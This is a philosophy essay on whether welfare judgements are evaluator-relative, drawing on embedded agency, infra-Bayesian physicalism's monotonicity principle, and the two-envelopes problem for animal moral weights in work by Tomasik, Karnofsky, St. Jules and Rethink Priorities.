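These revisions don't change the patients. The man in surgery has an open wound that he does not experience, whichever theory Priya holds. Her theory affects which of these facts she calls suffering and how much importance she gives it. A realist about welfare thinks there is also a fact about which of them makes the man's life go worse for him, and that Priya is trying to find it.

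### From embeddedness to relativism

A relativist could try to use these obstacles to show that no such fact exists. The argument might run as follows:

1. Everyone who evaluates a life is part of the world that contains that life.
2. An evaluator who is part of the world can have only an incomplete model of it, and of their own place in it.
3. The things an evaluator values, such as friendship and the absence of suffering, are high-level things in this model.
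4. So evaluators always judge a life from within their own model, and never from nowhere.
5. If nobody can judge a life from nowhere, there is no fact about how good it is that holds no matter who judges it.
6. So judgements of welfare are true or false only relative to an evaluator.

Demski and Garrabrant make the first two claims about embedded agents in general, and the third comes from them and Wentworth. Steps 4 to 6 are reconstructions. Step 4 stays close to what they wrote, but steps 5 and 6 go well beyond it, because none of them draws a relativist conclusion about welfare.

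The argument fails at step 5, because a limit on evaluators doesn't support a conclusion about what they are evaluating. Physicists are embedded too, and their models are incomplete, but the moon still has a mass. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still work out the consequences only very roughly. Those consequences follow whether or not anyone can calculate them. Wentworth's example of the missing friend also makes sense only if there is a fact about whether the friend was happy, even though you will never know it.

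Sometimes an evaluator can't possibly be right even though there is a fact to be right about. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately depart from it, so no map can be accurate, but the finished road will still have a definite route.

A life could work in a similar way if a man's rating of his own welfare changed that welfare. If he rates it 5 or less out of 10, he is so proud of his honesty that it rises to 10. If he rates it above 5, he feels like a fraud and it falls to 0. Every rating he could give is wrong. But once he has given himself a 4, his welfare is 10, and his wife can rate it correctly as long as she doesn't tell him. His judgement affects his welfare because it is one of the events in his life, not because welfare is relative to whoever is judging.

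### A better argument for the relativist

The relativist's best reply is that welfare isn't like a road. Everyone agrees what it would take for a map of the road to be accurate, even if nobody can draw one. But when two people judge a life, their models may also determine what they are judging. We could replace step 5 with two more careful steps:

- **5a.** A judgement of welfare is true or false only if something determines which features of a life its words refer to.
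- **5b.** Only the evaluator's own model can do this, because two models can predict everything that anyone will observe equally well and still pick out different features as suffering, or as good for someone.

Step 5a seems right. Step 5b draws on the pointers problem but claims much more than Wentworth does. He asks what the variables in a person's model correspond to, and thinks some of them, like "tree", correspond to patterns that a creature with a different model could find.

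Severe suffering looks more like a tree than a ghost. Someone who sees a burn make one patient flinch, guard the arm, lose sleep and plead for relief can predict how a burn will affect another patient or a dog. A creature from a solitary species could learn this without having the human concept of suffering. So step 5b seems false of Tom's shoulder, although it may be true of the man on morphine, because some of the features that usually occur together are present in him without the others.

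Even where step 5b is true, it may not lead to relativism. If Priya still used "suffering" for damage while Omar used it for a kind of experience, she could truly say that the man in surgery was suffering and Omar could truly say that he wasn't. But these would be two compatible facts about him, and both would hold no matter who was judging. A relativist about welfare must also claim that no further fact settles whether damage or experience makes the man's life go worse.

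The relativist may well be right about that, but the claim has little to do with being embedded. If Alexei's game contained a character in agony, he could know every detail of how the game works and predict everything the character will do, but he would still have to decide whether the agony is bad *for* the character. His position outside the game wouldn't help him. The pointers problem also arises in Wentworth's own model, even though he assumes, for simplicity, a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. So the improved argument depends on an old doubt about whether anything in the world makes value judgements true. It will convince people who share Mackie's suspicion of objective values, but it gives others no new reason to accept it.

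Limited models do cause a problem for a realist when the model is Tom's own. On a desire theory, Tom's welfare, *W*, depends on his attitudes, *A*, and the rest of his life, *L*. But Tom is embedded too, so his attitudes are about things in *his* model, and some of those things may not exist. Suppose he badly wants his dead father to be watching over him and proud of him. If there is no afterlife, nothing in *L* matches this desire. Priya might say that it is frustrated and that his life is worse for it. Omar might say that it doesn't count, since it could never have been satisfied. Tom's wife might take it as a wish to live as his father would have wanted, and say it is satisfied because he does. They will each get a different value for *W*.

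If nothing about Tom favours one of these translations, the result depends partly on who is translating, and the evaluator's standards, *E*, re-enter the formula. Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme case in which someone trying to help a toddler get what it wants can see that the toddler's picture of the world makes no sense, and that the right choice of questions could make it seem to want almost anything. But we can ask Tom what he would want if his father weren't there to watch, and he will often have an answer. Where he has none, and an idealised version of him would answer differently depending on how we idealised him, relativism about that part of his welfare is hard to avoid. This is a much smaller conclusion than step 6, and most of what matters to Tom, including his friends, his work and his shoulder, certainly exists.

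### Valuing computations instead of observations

Even if nobody can judge without a point of view, an evaluator could perhaps describe the world without giving itself a special place in it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to do this mathematically for an artificial agent.

Kosoy and Appel start from a fault in the standard theory of learning, which treats the world as whatever produces the agent's observations. This makes the agent's camera one of the most basic things in its world, so the agent takes seriously theories such as "if my camera goes black, the laws of physics will change." Kosoy and Appel object that throwing a towel over a camera shouldn't change physics. The theory is simple when the agent states it in terms of its own observations, but extremely complicated in terms of physics, because a camera is an intricate object with no special role in nature.

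Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it is meant for agents, like Emmy, whose hypotheses may not include their true environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single set of probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, where loss measures how bad the agent considers an outcome. An infra-Bayesian agent has many sets of probabilities. It finds each action's highest expected loss across these sets, then chooses the action for which that loss is lowest.

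Kosoy and Appel then make loss depend on which computations the physical world runs, rather than on what the agent observes or where the atoms are. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. The world runs that computation if someone enters it into a working calculator, works it out in their head or arranges 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. Roughly, a computation runs when something in the world depends on its result. On this view, a person's experience is also a computation, and it occurs whenever a brain, a computer or anything else runs it.

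Kosoy and Appel use this to answer the problem of ontological crises. An agent that values certain computations can replace classical physics with quantum physics and keep the same values, as long as its new theory implies that the same computations are running. They also distinguish an agent that wants to maximise its own happiness, whose loss function refers to the agent itself, from one that wants to maximise Alice's, whose loss function would be the same whichever agent held it.

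Simulating a life in order to judge it can recreate the suffering in it. If Priya could reproduce Tom's pain in her head in complete detail to find out how bad it was, the pain would happen again. An idealised judge who imagined every possible life this vividly would bring all those lives into existence, including the terrible ones. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* recommends that an agent use less detailed knowledge where a full simulation would do harm. We can know that something would be unpleasant without knowing precisely what it would be like.

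But an observer-neutral description of the world doesn't provide a neutral standard of value. All agents of this kind define their losses over the same things, so it is easy to say whether two of them have the same values. Priya and Omar could write down exactly where they disagree, but they couldn't use the theory to settle who was right. Kosoy and Appel discuss an agent that wants as much diamond as possible. We could define diamond by how it looks and behaves or by its molecular structure, and the two definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in another. Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right choice, and that human values seem much the same, except that they depend on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Priya's problem would remain for an agent that values the absence of suffering, because someone would still have to specify which computations are suffering.

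It is also uncertain whether there is an objective fact about which computations are running, a question Kosoy and Appel raise themselves. In their theory, a computation counts as running if an agent's hypothesis states its result, which makes the matter look subjective. But the agent is part of the physical world, so its knowledge of the result is a physical fact that other agents can recognise. They conclude only that whether a computation is running may be objective after all.

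### Whether a suffering mind can make things worse

In the original theory, an agent can be certain that some computations are running, but never that a particular one isn't, because some tiny detail of the world that nobody has examined might depend on it. Kosoy and Appel build this asymmetry into the mathematics, partly so that a closer look at the world can only narrow the agent's uncertainty. The asymmetry matters for welfare because the agent also prepares for the worst case, so it acts as though anything bad that it can't rule out were already happening.

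Suppose an evaluator assigns a loss of 10 to a world with no minds. A suffering mind adds 5 to the loss, and a happy mind subtracts 8. The theory uses the highest loss the evaluator can't rule out, given that other minds might also be running.

| Minds certain to be running | Evaluator's own loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 15 |
| Only the suffering mind | 15 | 15 |
| Only the happy mind | 2 | 7 |
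| Both | 7 | 7 |

By the evaluator's own figures, the suffering mind always makes things worse by 5. But it doesn't change the worst-case loss, because the evaluator was already allowing for it. The happy mind still reduces that loss by 8. This is an instance of what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never increase the loss.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* explains the result with a bargain. If the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, a child will get an ice cream. The agent supposes that the unexplored insides of quarks already contain countless copies of this torture, so one more adds almost nothing. It doesn't suppose that they contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good. So it accepts the bargain. This explanation requires a second, identical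 instance of an experience to matter less than the first. One reason to find this plausible is that a computer that runs every step of a simulation twice to check for errors doesn't seem to make the simulated person suffer twice as much.

The torture example follows from Kosoy and Appel's original account, though it doesn't appear there. They say that a selfish agent must treat its own death as the worst possible outcome and must welcome extra copies of itself. For an agent that cares about other things, the worst outcome is instead the destruction of everything that matters. They call this odd, and note that people can imagine worlds that seem worse than nothing.

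The agent can still prefer happiness to suffering, although the popular summary, that it acts as if no event had negative value, could suggest otherwise. If it could turn the suffering mind into the happy one, the worst-case loss would fall from 15 to 7. But it can't count suffering as worse than nothing. If a dying patient's only alternatives were agony and dreamless unconsciousness, the agent would see no gain in unconsciousness. On this view, no life can have negative welfare overall.

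Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, which they list in rough order of plausibility:

- A perfect physicalist would obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never needed them to be.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent may prefer death to a terrible life because it gives some probability to an afterlife.
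- We should accept the principle, odd consequences and all.

The first response may explain why people disagree with the theory, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong. The third makes the badness of agony depend on the wrong thing. Someone who is sure there is no afterlife can think a life of pure torture is worse than none, and seems no less reasonable for it. The second response looks best because the formalism is much easier to doubt than the badness of torture.

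Kosoy and Appel think the practical damage might be limited. A machine that had learned a person's values in this form would make an error when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if a great deal had already gone wrong. That makes the error less likely to matter, but no less wrong. A commenter on the ice cream example replies that the principle follows only if the agent must allow that anything might be running somewhere, and that nobody yet knows whether the theory needs this assumption. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors called the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and said that every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange.

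*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the 2025 revision, drops the principle. It changes how the agent works out which computations are running, so that the agent no longer has to allow for every computation that might be hidden. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair, but expected it to make learning harder. An evaluator can then use the figures in the middle column of the table, where a suffering mind makes the world worse by 5. But the revised theory would work just as well for an evaluator who entered 0 instead, or who counted the suffering as a benefit.

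## Using one's own experience as the unit of welfare

To measure how bad a creature's suffering is, an evaluator needs a unit. The obvious choice is the evaluator's own suffering, because it is the only suffering they have felt. For example, Tom might ask how many hours of his burning shoulder would be as bad for him as an hour with a broken leg is for a chicken.

People who give money to help animals need answers to questions like this. A being's moral weight is how much its welfare counts relative to that of a reference being, usually a human. If a chicken's moral weight is 0.01, helping a hundred chickens does as much good as helping one human to the same degree. But nobody knows a chicken's moral weight, and when we average over the possibilities, changing the unit can change whom we should help.

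### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines that two elephants and a human are about to feel temporary pain. We can spare the elephants or the human, but not both. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, a figure he knows is wrong but uses to keep the example simple. He gives even odds to two views. On the first, every animal counts equally, so sparing the elephants is twice as good as sparing the human. On the second, animals count in proportion to their neurons, so sparing the elephants is only 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 as good.

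| | Two elephants, if the human counts as 1 | The human, if the two elephants count as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every animal counts equally | 2 | 1/2 |
| Animals count by their neurons | 1/2 | 2 |
| Average at even odds | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the two envelopes problem for moral weights, changing the unit of measurement reverses the decision. If we measure in human units, the two elephants are worth 1.25 humans, so we should spare the elephants. If we measure in elephant units, the human is worth 1.25 times as much as the two elephants, so we should spare the human.

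The name comes from a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another. You choose envelope A, and someone offers to swap it for envelope B. B is equally likely to hold twice or half as much as A, so it seems that B holds 1.25 times as much on average and that you should swap. But by the same reasoning, someone holding B should swap it for A.

*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) argues that the average ratio of B to A is 1.25, but that it is a mistake to use this ratio to decide whether to swap. Suppose you hold envelope A, and the two envelopes contain $10 and $20. If A has the $10, you gain $10 by swapping, and if it has the $20, you lose $10. The ratio makes the gain look larger than the loss because it measures both in units of the amount in A, which is $10 when you gain and $20 when you lose. The decision should depend on the average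 amount in each envelope, which is $15 for both.

We can avoid the mistake by using the total in both envelopes as the unit. A and B then each hold either a third or two thirds of the total, which averages to a half. Ackermans proves that a unit is safe if, roughly, it has the same expected size in each of the cases we are averaging over. The proof is about money, but it suggests asking whether it is a human's welfare or an elephant's that stays the same size when we move from one view to the other.

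In general, let *H* be the value of helping a human and *C* the value of helping some other creature. If we are unsure of the ratio between them, the average of *C*/*H* is not the inverse of the average of *H*/*C*. As long as the ratio is positive and can take more than one value,

E(*H*/*C*) > 1/E(*C*/*H*).

This happens because inverting a very small ratio produces a very large one. In the elephant case, the inverse of the average ratio is 1/1.25, or 0.8, but the average of the inverted ratios is 1.25.

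### Money for chickens

The problem affects real decisions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they are at least 1–10% as important.

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, worked through an example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. In human units, a chicken's expected moral weight is

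0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005.

A grant that helps 300,000 chickens is then worth as much as helping 1,500 humans, so it is better than a grant that helps 1,000 humans. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens is worth only as much as helping 500 humans, so it is worse.

If the chicken is the unit instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number, say a million, on the second. On average, a human is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,050 chickens. The grant that helps 1,000 humans is now worth about 500 million chickens, far more than the other two. The problem is even worse if chickens count for nothing on the second view, because calculating a human's value in chickens would then require dividing by zero.

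Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive, but he was uneasy about using it without a clear principle for choosing between the two.

### Not knowing the facts and not knowing what matters

Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem when we are unsure about facts, but not when we are unsure about morality. Suppose Priya cares only about pleasure, and measures it by how fast neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured a human at 1. They have studied elephants less closely, but two elephants together are equally likely to total 1/2 or 2. Their expected total is 1.25, so Priya should favour the elephants over the human.

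No equally good argument favours the human, because the human's figure is 1 in both cases. If Priya used the elephants' pleasure as her unit, that unit might be 1/2 or 2. She would be like someone who counts money in units of whatever is in envelope A.

But suppose Priya knows all the facts about both brains and can't decide whether an elephant's pain matters as much as a human's or a quarter as much. Tomasik represents the two views by separate utility functions. On *f*₁, the human is worth 1 and the two elephants 1/2. On *f*₂, the human is worth 1 and the two elephants 2. If we average the functions, the elephants win by 1.25 to 1. But a utility function has no natural unit. If we multiply *f*₁ by 1,000, the averages become

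human: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5

two elephants: 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 2 = 251,

and the human wins instead. This is the same difficulty as comparing Tom's utility with Alan's, except that here the two scales belong to two moral views that Priya is considering.

Moral realism doesn't remove this difficulty. Even if Priya were sure that one of the views is objectively correct, and the probabilities expressed her confidence in each, she would still have no fact from which to work out how many units of *f*₁ equal one unit of *f*₂.

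As with people's preferences, we could score the worst outcome, in which all three individuals suffer, as 0 on both views, and the best, in which none does, as 1. Sparing the elephants then scores two thirds if every animal counts equally and one third if animals count by their neurons. Sparing the human scores one third on the first view and two thirds on the second. Both options average a half, so we should be indifferent. But Tomasik doesn't recommend the rule. Someone torn between caring only about themselves and caring about every animal on earth would probably have to be selfish, because it is much easier to improve one's own life by a given fraction than to improve every animal's life by the same fraction.

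Tomasik prefers to think of his mind as a parliament. One faction might value a chicken at two thirds of a human and another at a tenth. He lets the factions bargain over how to divide his time and money instead of averaging their values to 0.38.

It can be hard to tell whether someone's uncertainty is factual or moral. A person who says that brain size matters may think that animals with small brains feel less pain, which is a factual claim, or that equally intense pain matters less in a small brain, which is a moral one. Both people will multiply by the number of neurons, but on Tomasik's account only the person making the factual claim can justifiably average the result with other estimates.

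### A pain that stays the same

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules (2024) argues that most of our uncertainty about animals is about facts, and that human welfare is the right unit. He had been very sceptical of such comparisons himself until about December 2023. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We value our own experiences directly. Tom minds the burning in his shoulder, whatever he believes about nerves.
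2. So when we learn how pain works, our own pain doesn't come to seem better or worse.
3. Theories of consciousness differ enormously, but all of them are meant to explain experiences like ours.
4. We can therefore give a human pain the same value on every theory, and ask how much of the same thing other animals have.
5. So we should fix *H* and use the average of *C*/*H*.

If we discovered that people have about 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, their headaches wouldn't matter any less. St. Jules compares learning that animals are conscious with learning that ice is water. Someone who had already measured the amount of liquid water in the world would conclude that there was more water than they had thought, but wouldn't revise that figure.

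He also quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who describes spraining his ankle while playing soccer. For five seconds Muehlhauser doesn't notice, and then he feels a rush of pain and hopes that nothing like it happens to fish. If an injured fish undergoes only what he did during those five seconds, he isn't sure he cares. He can wonder about this without a theory of pain, because he can refer to his pain as "whatever this is".

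We can't use a chicken's experience as the unit in the same way, because we understand a chicken's suffering only by comparison with our own, and chickens may not suffer at all. So St. Jules would accept the figure of 0.005 in Karnofsky's example and reject the calculation in chicken units. Keeping the human unit fixed generally gives animals more weight than the alternatives do.

A reader of the essay suggested using the geometric mean, which would remove the reversal. In the elephant case, the geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is the square root of 2 × 1/2, which is 1, so we get the same answer in either unit. St. Jules replies that expected value gives no justification for using the geometric mean. The method also fails if there is any chance that an animal has no welfare, because the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0 is 0.

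The argument from experience seems right about how bad Tom's pain is for Tom. But it doesn't help someone who accepts that an elephant's pain feels just like Tom's and still wonders whether the elephant's pain matters as much. St. Jules also doubts that the argument works for every dispute about consciousness. One person may think pain matters because of its phenomenal feel, while an illusionist may think it matters because of the beliefs and reactions it produces. They value different things, so there may be nothing in Tom's pain that has the same value on both views.

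### Giving every human a score of 1

In its Moral Weight Project, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates the welfare ranges of farmed animals, using a human's welfare range as the unit. A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. The researchers combined evidence about animals' brains and behaviour with different theories of what this evidence shows about the intensity of their pleasures and pains. On every theory, a human's welfare range is 1, and 0 means no welfare at all.

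Suppose a chicken's range is 0.1 of a human's on one theory and 0.5 on another, and the theories are equally likely. The average is 0.3. If we used the chicken as the unit instead, a human's range would be 10 or 2, with an average of 6, whereas the inverse of 0.3 is only about 3.3. The project uses the human as the unit, so its figure is 0.3. A range describes only what a hen is capable of feeling, so to work out how bad a cage is for her, we also need to know how much it lowers her welfare. If it lowers her welfare by a fifth of her range, the loss is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of a human's range.

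Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities whom St. Jules credits with helping to suggest his approach, has defended the project against Tomasik's objection. He points out that the project assumes a single moral theory, hedonism. The theories it averages differ on questions such as whether a large brain is a sign of intense pain, and none includes the claim that pain matters more in a large brain. Shiller adds that two fixed points are enough to put all the theories on one scale, just as two agreed temperatures are enough to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. Human pain is a suitable fixed point because a pricked finger hurts the same amount whichever theory about brain size and pain turns out to be true.

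He admits that hedonism is unpopular, and that it is somewhat mysterious how we could have direct access to how much we are able to suffer. The second point matters because the project uses a whole welfare range as its unit. Everyone has felt minor pain, such as a pricked finger, but few people have felt anything close to the worst pain a human can feel, and those who have must rely on memory, which may be unreliable.

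Shiller also considers someone who thinks there is no further fact behind the evidence about brains and behaviour. For that person, asking how much a shrimp suffers is asking how we want to classify its states. Shiller says this amounts to rejecting realism about welfare ranges, and that it would be a problem for the project's aims and foundations, not its method. That is fair, but then the human unit solves the problem only for people who already believe there is a fact about how much a shrimp can suffer. A relativist could accept the arithmetic but deny that it measures anything independent of the evaluator.

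### Several experiences to measure by

Even one person's experience doesn't provide a single unit of welfare. Tom dislikes the pain in his shoulder, and he also wants to live independently because he thinks it would be better. St. Jules calls the second attitude a belief-like preference because it involves a judgement about what is good. Suppose there is an even chance that satisfying Tom's preference matters half as much or twice as much as relieving his pain. On average, the preference is worth 1.25 times as much as the pain if we fix the value of the pain, but the pain is worth 1.25 times as much as the preference if we fix the value of the preference. The two envelopes problem therefore arises within one person's welfare as well as in comparisons between humans and animals.

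The same thing can happen with two pains. St. Jules is unsure how his own past pains compare in intensity, and even doubts that there is a precise fact about how they compare.

He suggests doing the calculation separately for each reference point, meaning an experience or other source of value that we hold fixed. If the reference point *R* is a particular pain, for example, we calculate the average of *H*/*R* for humans and of *C*/*R* for chickens, then do the same with another *R*. We can combine the results for two reference points if we know how they compare. Otherwise, we need a method that doesn't require a common unit, such as a moral parliament.

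St. Jules argues that chickens could still do fairly well under this method. Suppose both values are never negative. Suppose also that, for any level a human's value might reach, a chicken has at least half as much chance of reaching one hundredth of that level. In symbols, for every positive *x*,

P(*C*/*R* ≥ *x*/100) ≥ 0.5 × P(*H*/*R* ≥ *x*).

It follows that

E(*C*/*R*) ≥ 0.5 × 0.01 × E(*H*/*R*) = 0.005 × E(*H*/*R*).

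We can see why if we calculate each average by adding up the chances of reaching each level. The chance that a chicken's weight reaches a given level is at least half the chance that a human's weight reaches a level one hundred times higher. So a chicken's expected weight is at least 0.005 times a human's, as in Karnofsky's example, whichever reference point we use.

But the result depends on whether chickens have a good enough chance of sharing in whatever *R* measures. For physical pain, this seems plausible. St. Jules thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a burn or a broken bone causes a chicken about as much suffering as it would cause a human. For belief-like preferences, he relies partly on experiments with other animals. Pigs that had learned to press levers one way when a drug made them anxious, and another way when they weren't anxious, also pressed them the first way when other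 things made them anxious. They may have recognised that they felt bad, or they may have responded to their state without being aware of it, as people with certain kinds of brain damage can respond to objects they aren't aware of seeing. St. Jules doesn't know of any such experiment with birds. If *R* is Tom's wish for independence, it seems generous to assume that a chicken has half a human's chance of having something one hundredth as important.

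Even a small chance that an animal suffers as much as we do can have a large effect. If there is one chance in a thousand that an insect's pain matters as much as a human's, then in expectation two thousand insects in pain matter more than one human in pain. A commenter on St. Jules's essay objected that this makes the method vulnerable to fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything. St. Jules agrees, but blames maximising expected value. He would set some resources aside for views that are more cautious about small probabilities. He adds that anyone who ignores chickens because they have only a 1% chance of mattering should also refuse to bet everything on a project that has a 1% chance of helping humans. This demand for consistency seems reasonable, but it leaves open how cautious to be.

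### Suffering that nobody can report

A human brain might also contain more suffering than the person knows about. Perhaps some part of Tom's brain is conscious but not connected to the part that speaks, so he can't notice or report its suffering. If so, Tom's own experience is only part of the experience in a human brain.

St. Jules would keep the experience that people can report as the unit and count any hidden minds as additional beings. This is consistent, but a human with hidden minds would then be worth more than 1. Suppose a human brain had ten hidden minds, each worth a tenth of the mind that can report its experience, and a chicken's brain had none. The whole human would be worth 2, so a chicken worth 0.3 of the reporting mind would be worth only 0.15 of the whole human.

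The number of hidden minds might also grow very quickly with the size of a brain. Tom's brain would presumably still be conscious without one of its neurons. If we count it with and without that neuron as two minds, we have to do the same for every other neuron and combination of neurons. Ten neurons that all connect with each other form 1,023 combinations, and twenty form more than a million. Real brains are less densely connected, and most combinations wouldn't be conscious. But if we gave even a small probability to counting minds in a way like this, a single whale could have a greater expected moral weight than all living humans.

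St. Jules finds this absurd. He is fairly confident that the brain with the neuron and the brain without it are both conscious, but he doesn't think their suffering adds together. He treats how to count overlapping minds as a moral question, so it doesn't belong in an average over factual theories. He also thinks separate hidden minds are unlikely, because the activities that seem to matter happen late in the brain's processing, after it has combined a lot of information.

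This is a sensible reply to the whale example, but it limits his claim that uncertainty about animals is mostly factual. The number of sufferers can matter as much as how intensely each one suffers. If we know everything about a brain and still have to decide how many sufferers to count in it, fixing the value of our own pain won't settle the number.

### Whether feeling a pain reveals an amount

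Another commenter on St. Jules's essay doubts that we can fix the value of our own pain at all. The commenter imagines a robot that can't feel anything but has worked out the correct theory of welfare, so it knows that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe. If God told the robot that a stubbed toe contains one unit of suffering, or a thousandth of a unit, neither figure would surprise it. Even if God made it feel a pain and said that this is what stubbing a toe is like, the robot would have had no reason to expect a stronger or weaker one. The commenter thinks every theory of welfare has the same limit, because it implies how pains compare but not how much suffering any of them contains.

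If so, people might have different amounts of welfare on different theories. Suppose there are two theories, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. On the first, helping a human is worth *H*₁ and helping a chicken *C*₁, and on the second they are worth *H*₂ and *C*₂. The ratio of the two expected values is

E(*C*)/E(*H*) = *p*₁(*H*₁/*H̄*)(*C*₁/*H*₁) + *p*₂(*H*₂/*H̄*)(*C*₂/*H*₂),

where *H̄* = *p*₁*H*₁ + *p*₂*H*₂ is the expected value for the human. The formula averages the ratios of chicken to human, but gives more weight to a theory on which humans have more welfare. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are equal, the extra weights disappear and we get St. Jules's answer.

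In the commenter's example, the first theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies that a chicken is worth one ten-billionth of a human. The second has a probability of 0.1 and implies that a chicken is worth a hundredth of a human. The result depends heavily on how we compare the value of a human across the two theories.

| Human welfare on the first theory compared with the second | Chicken's expected value relative to a human's |
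|---|---|
| Ten times as much | about 0.0001 |
| The same | about 0.001 |
| One tenth as much | about 0.005 |

The reversal disappears once we choose a row. In the middle row, a human is worth about 1,000 chickens whichever species we use as the unit. The reversal arose because we changed rows, without saying so, when we changed units. In this example, the commenter agrees with St. Jules that the middle row is the right one, since the theories disagree only about chickens.

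The commenter thinks the figures for human welfare should differ between other pairs of theories. On one theory, welfare might be proportional to the number of neurons, and on another, to the square of that number. Suppose a human has a thousand times as many neurons as the simplest creature that can feel anything. The human then has a thousand times that creature's welfare on the first theory and a million times on the second. The commenter takes this to mean that humans have a thousand times more welfare on the second theory than on the first.

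St. Jules replies that both theories are meant to explain the same stubbed toe, so we should give it the same value under both. He compares this with gravity, where we can relate Newton's theory to Einstein's through the observations both were meant to explain.

His reply seems right about the neurons. Humans have more welfare on the second theory than on the first only if the simplest creature has the same amount on both. If we hold the human's welfare fixed instead, the simplest creature's falls from a thousandth of the human's to a millionth. The commenter uses the simplest creature's experience as the unit, and it is hard to see why we should prefer an experience nobody has ever had to our own.

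The example of the robot is harder to answer. If feeling a pain revealed how much suffering it contained, that amount would be the same whichever theory was true, so *H*₁ and *H*₂ would be equal. (We might have to lower the probability of a theory that predicted much milder pain.) If feeling a pain reveals no amount, there may be no amount to reveal. Tom knows that his shoulder hurts *this* much. For it to hurt exactly this much and still contain ten times more suffering on one theory than on another, suffering would need an absolute size beyond how bad it feels. A hedonist has little reason to believe in such a size, though someone who does will find the objection convincing. The commenter admitted to getting stuck on the mathematics and conceded that St. Jules might be right.

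### A human foot and a glass of water

Choosing a unit doesn't usually make the thing we measure relative. People used to measure length by the human foot, but a table two feet long would have been just as long if nobody had ever had feet. If a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's, then a human's is three times a chicken's, and both statements are true no matter who makes them.

The same is true of the elephants, as long as we are unsure only about facts. If we knew how much pain they were about to feel, we would spare the same individuals whether we counted in elephant units or human ones. The two units lead to different choices only because we are averaging over several possibilities. So the choice of unit can affect whom an uncertain evaluator should help, but not how much anyone would gain.

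But St. Jules also writes that our moral views are "justifiably human-relative", because our reasons come from human experience. This could mean that Tom's pain is a sample, like a glass of water that someone holds up to show what "water" means. Whether a distant lake contains water doesn't depend on who is holding the glass. It could also mean that another creature's condition is bad only because it resembles ours. The two readings differ in the case of an animal in a state that it would do anything to escape, but that is unlike anything a human has ever felt. On the first reading, we can admit that our sample was too narrow and that the state may still be bad for the animal. On the second, the state isn't bad by our standard, though it might be by the standard of an evaluator who had felt something like it. The second reading is relativism about welfare, but the case for a human unit requires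 only the first.

We have no test for whether a chicken's condition is enough like Tom's to count as the same thing, as chemists have for whether the lake contains water, and in some cases there may be no exact answer. In *Welfare and moral weights*, an overview of his series of essays, St. Jules argues that comparisons of welfare become vaguer the more two beings differ. If it is indeterminate whether a shrimp's welfare range is a tenth or a hundredth of ours, an evaluator who writes down either number is partly choosing it. The pain of a burned chicken is more plausibly a fact that we can measure in human units without inventing it.

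## Whether evaluators with different experiences can agree

When humans measure a chicken's pain in units of human pain, the chicken can't dispute the result. But we might one day meet aliens who could measure our pain in units of their own. A human and an alien could then disagree about which of them to help, even if both were impartial and shared the same beliefs about how their brains might differ.

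### A rescue in space

The commenter titotal describes such a case in a reply to Derek Shiller's *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024). You and a friend are travelling in space when you meet two aliens in a ship about as advanced as yours. Before anyone has learnt the others' language, an accident throws your friend one way and one of the aliens the other. You and the remaining alien can save only one of them. Your friend is slightly closer, so rescuing your friend is slightly more likely to work. For simplicity, titotal supposes that a being counts in strict proportion to the number of neurons in its brain.

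You know nothing about alien brains, so you guess that they have as many neurons as yours, *N*, and then allow for error. You give a 50% chance to *N*, a 25% chance to *N*/10 and a 25% chance to 10*N*. The alien's expected number of neurons is

0.5 × *N* + 0.25 × *N*/10 + 0.25 × 10*N* = 3.025*N*,

so you should save the alien, even though your friend is closer. But the alien beside you, whose brain has *P* neurons, makes the same calculation and expects a human to have 3.025*P*. You therefore want to save the alien's friend, and the alien wants to save yours. The two elephants raised the same problem for one evaluator who could choose either unit, but here each unit has its own defender.

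Titotal thinks this reasoning is clearly wrong because the two positions are symmetrical, so each side should count the other equally and save whoever is closer. Titotal adds that a method that is wrong about aliens is probably wrong about chickens and elephants too.

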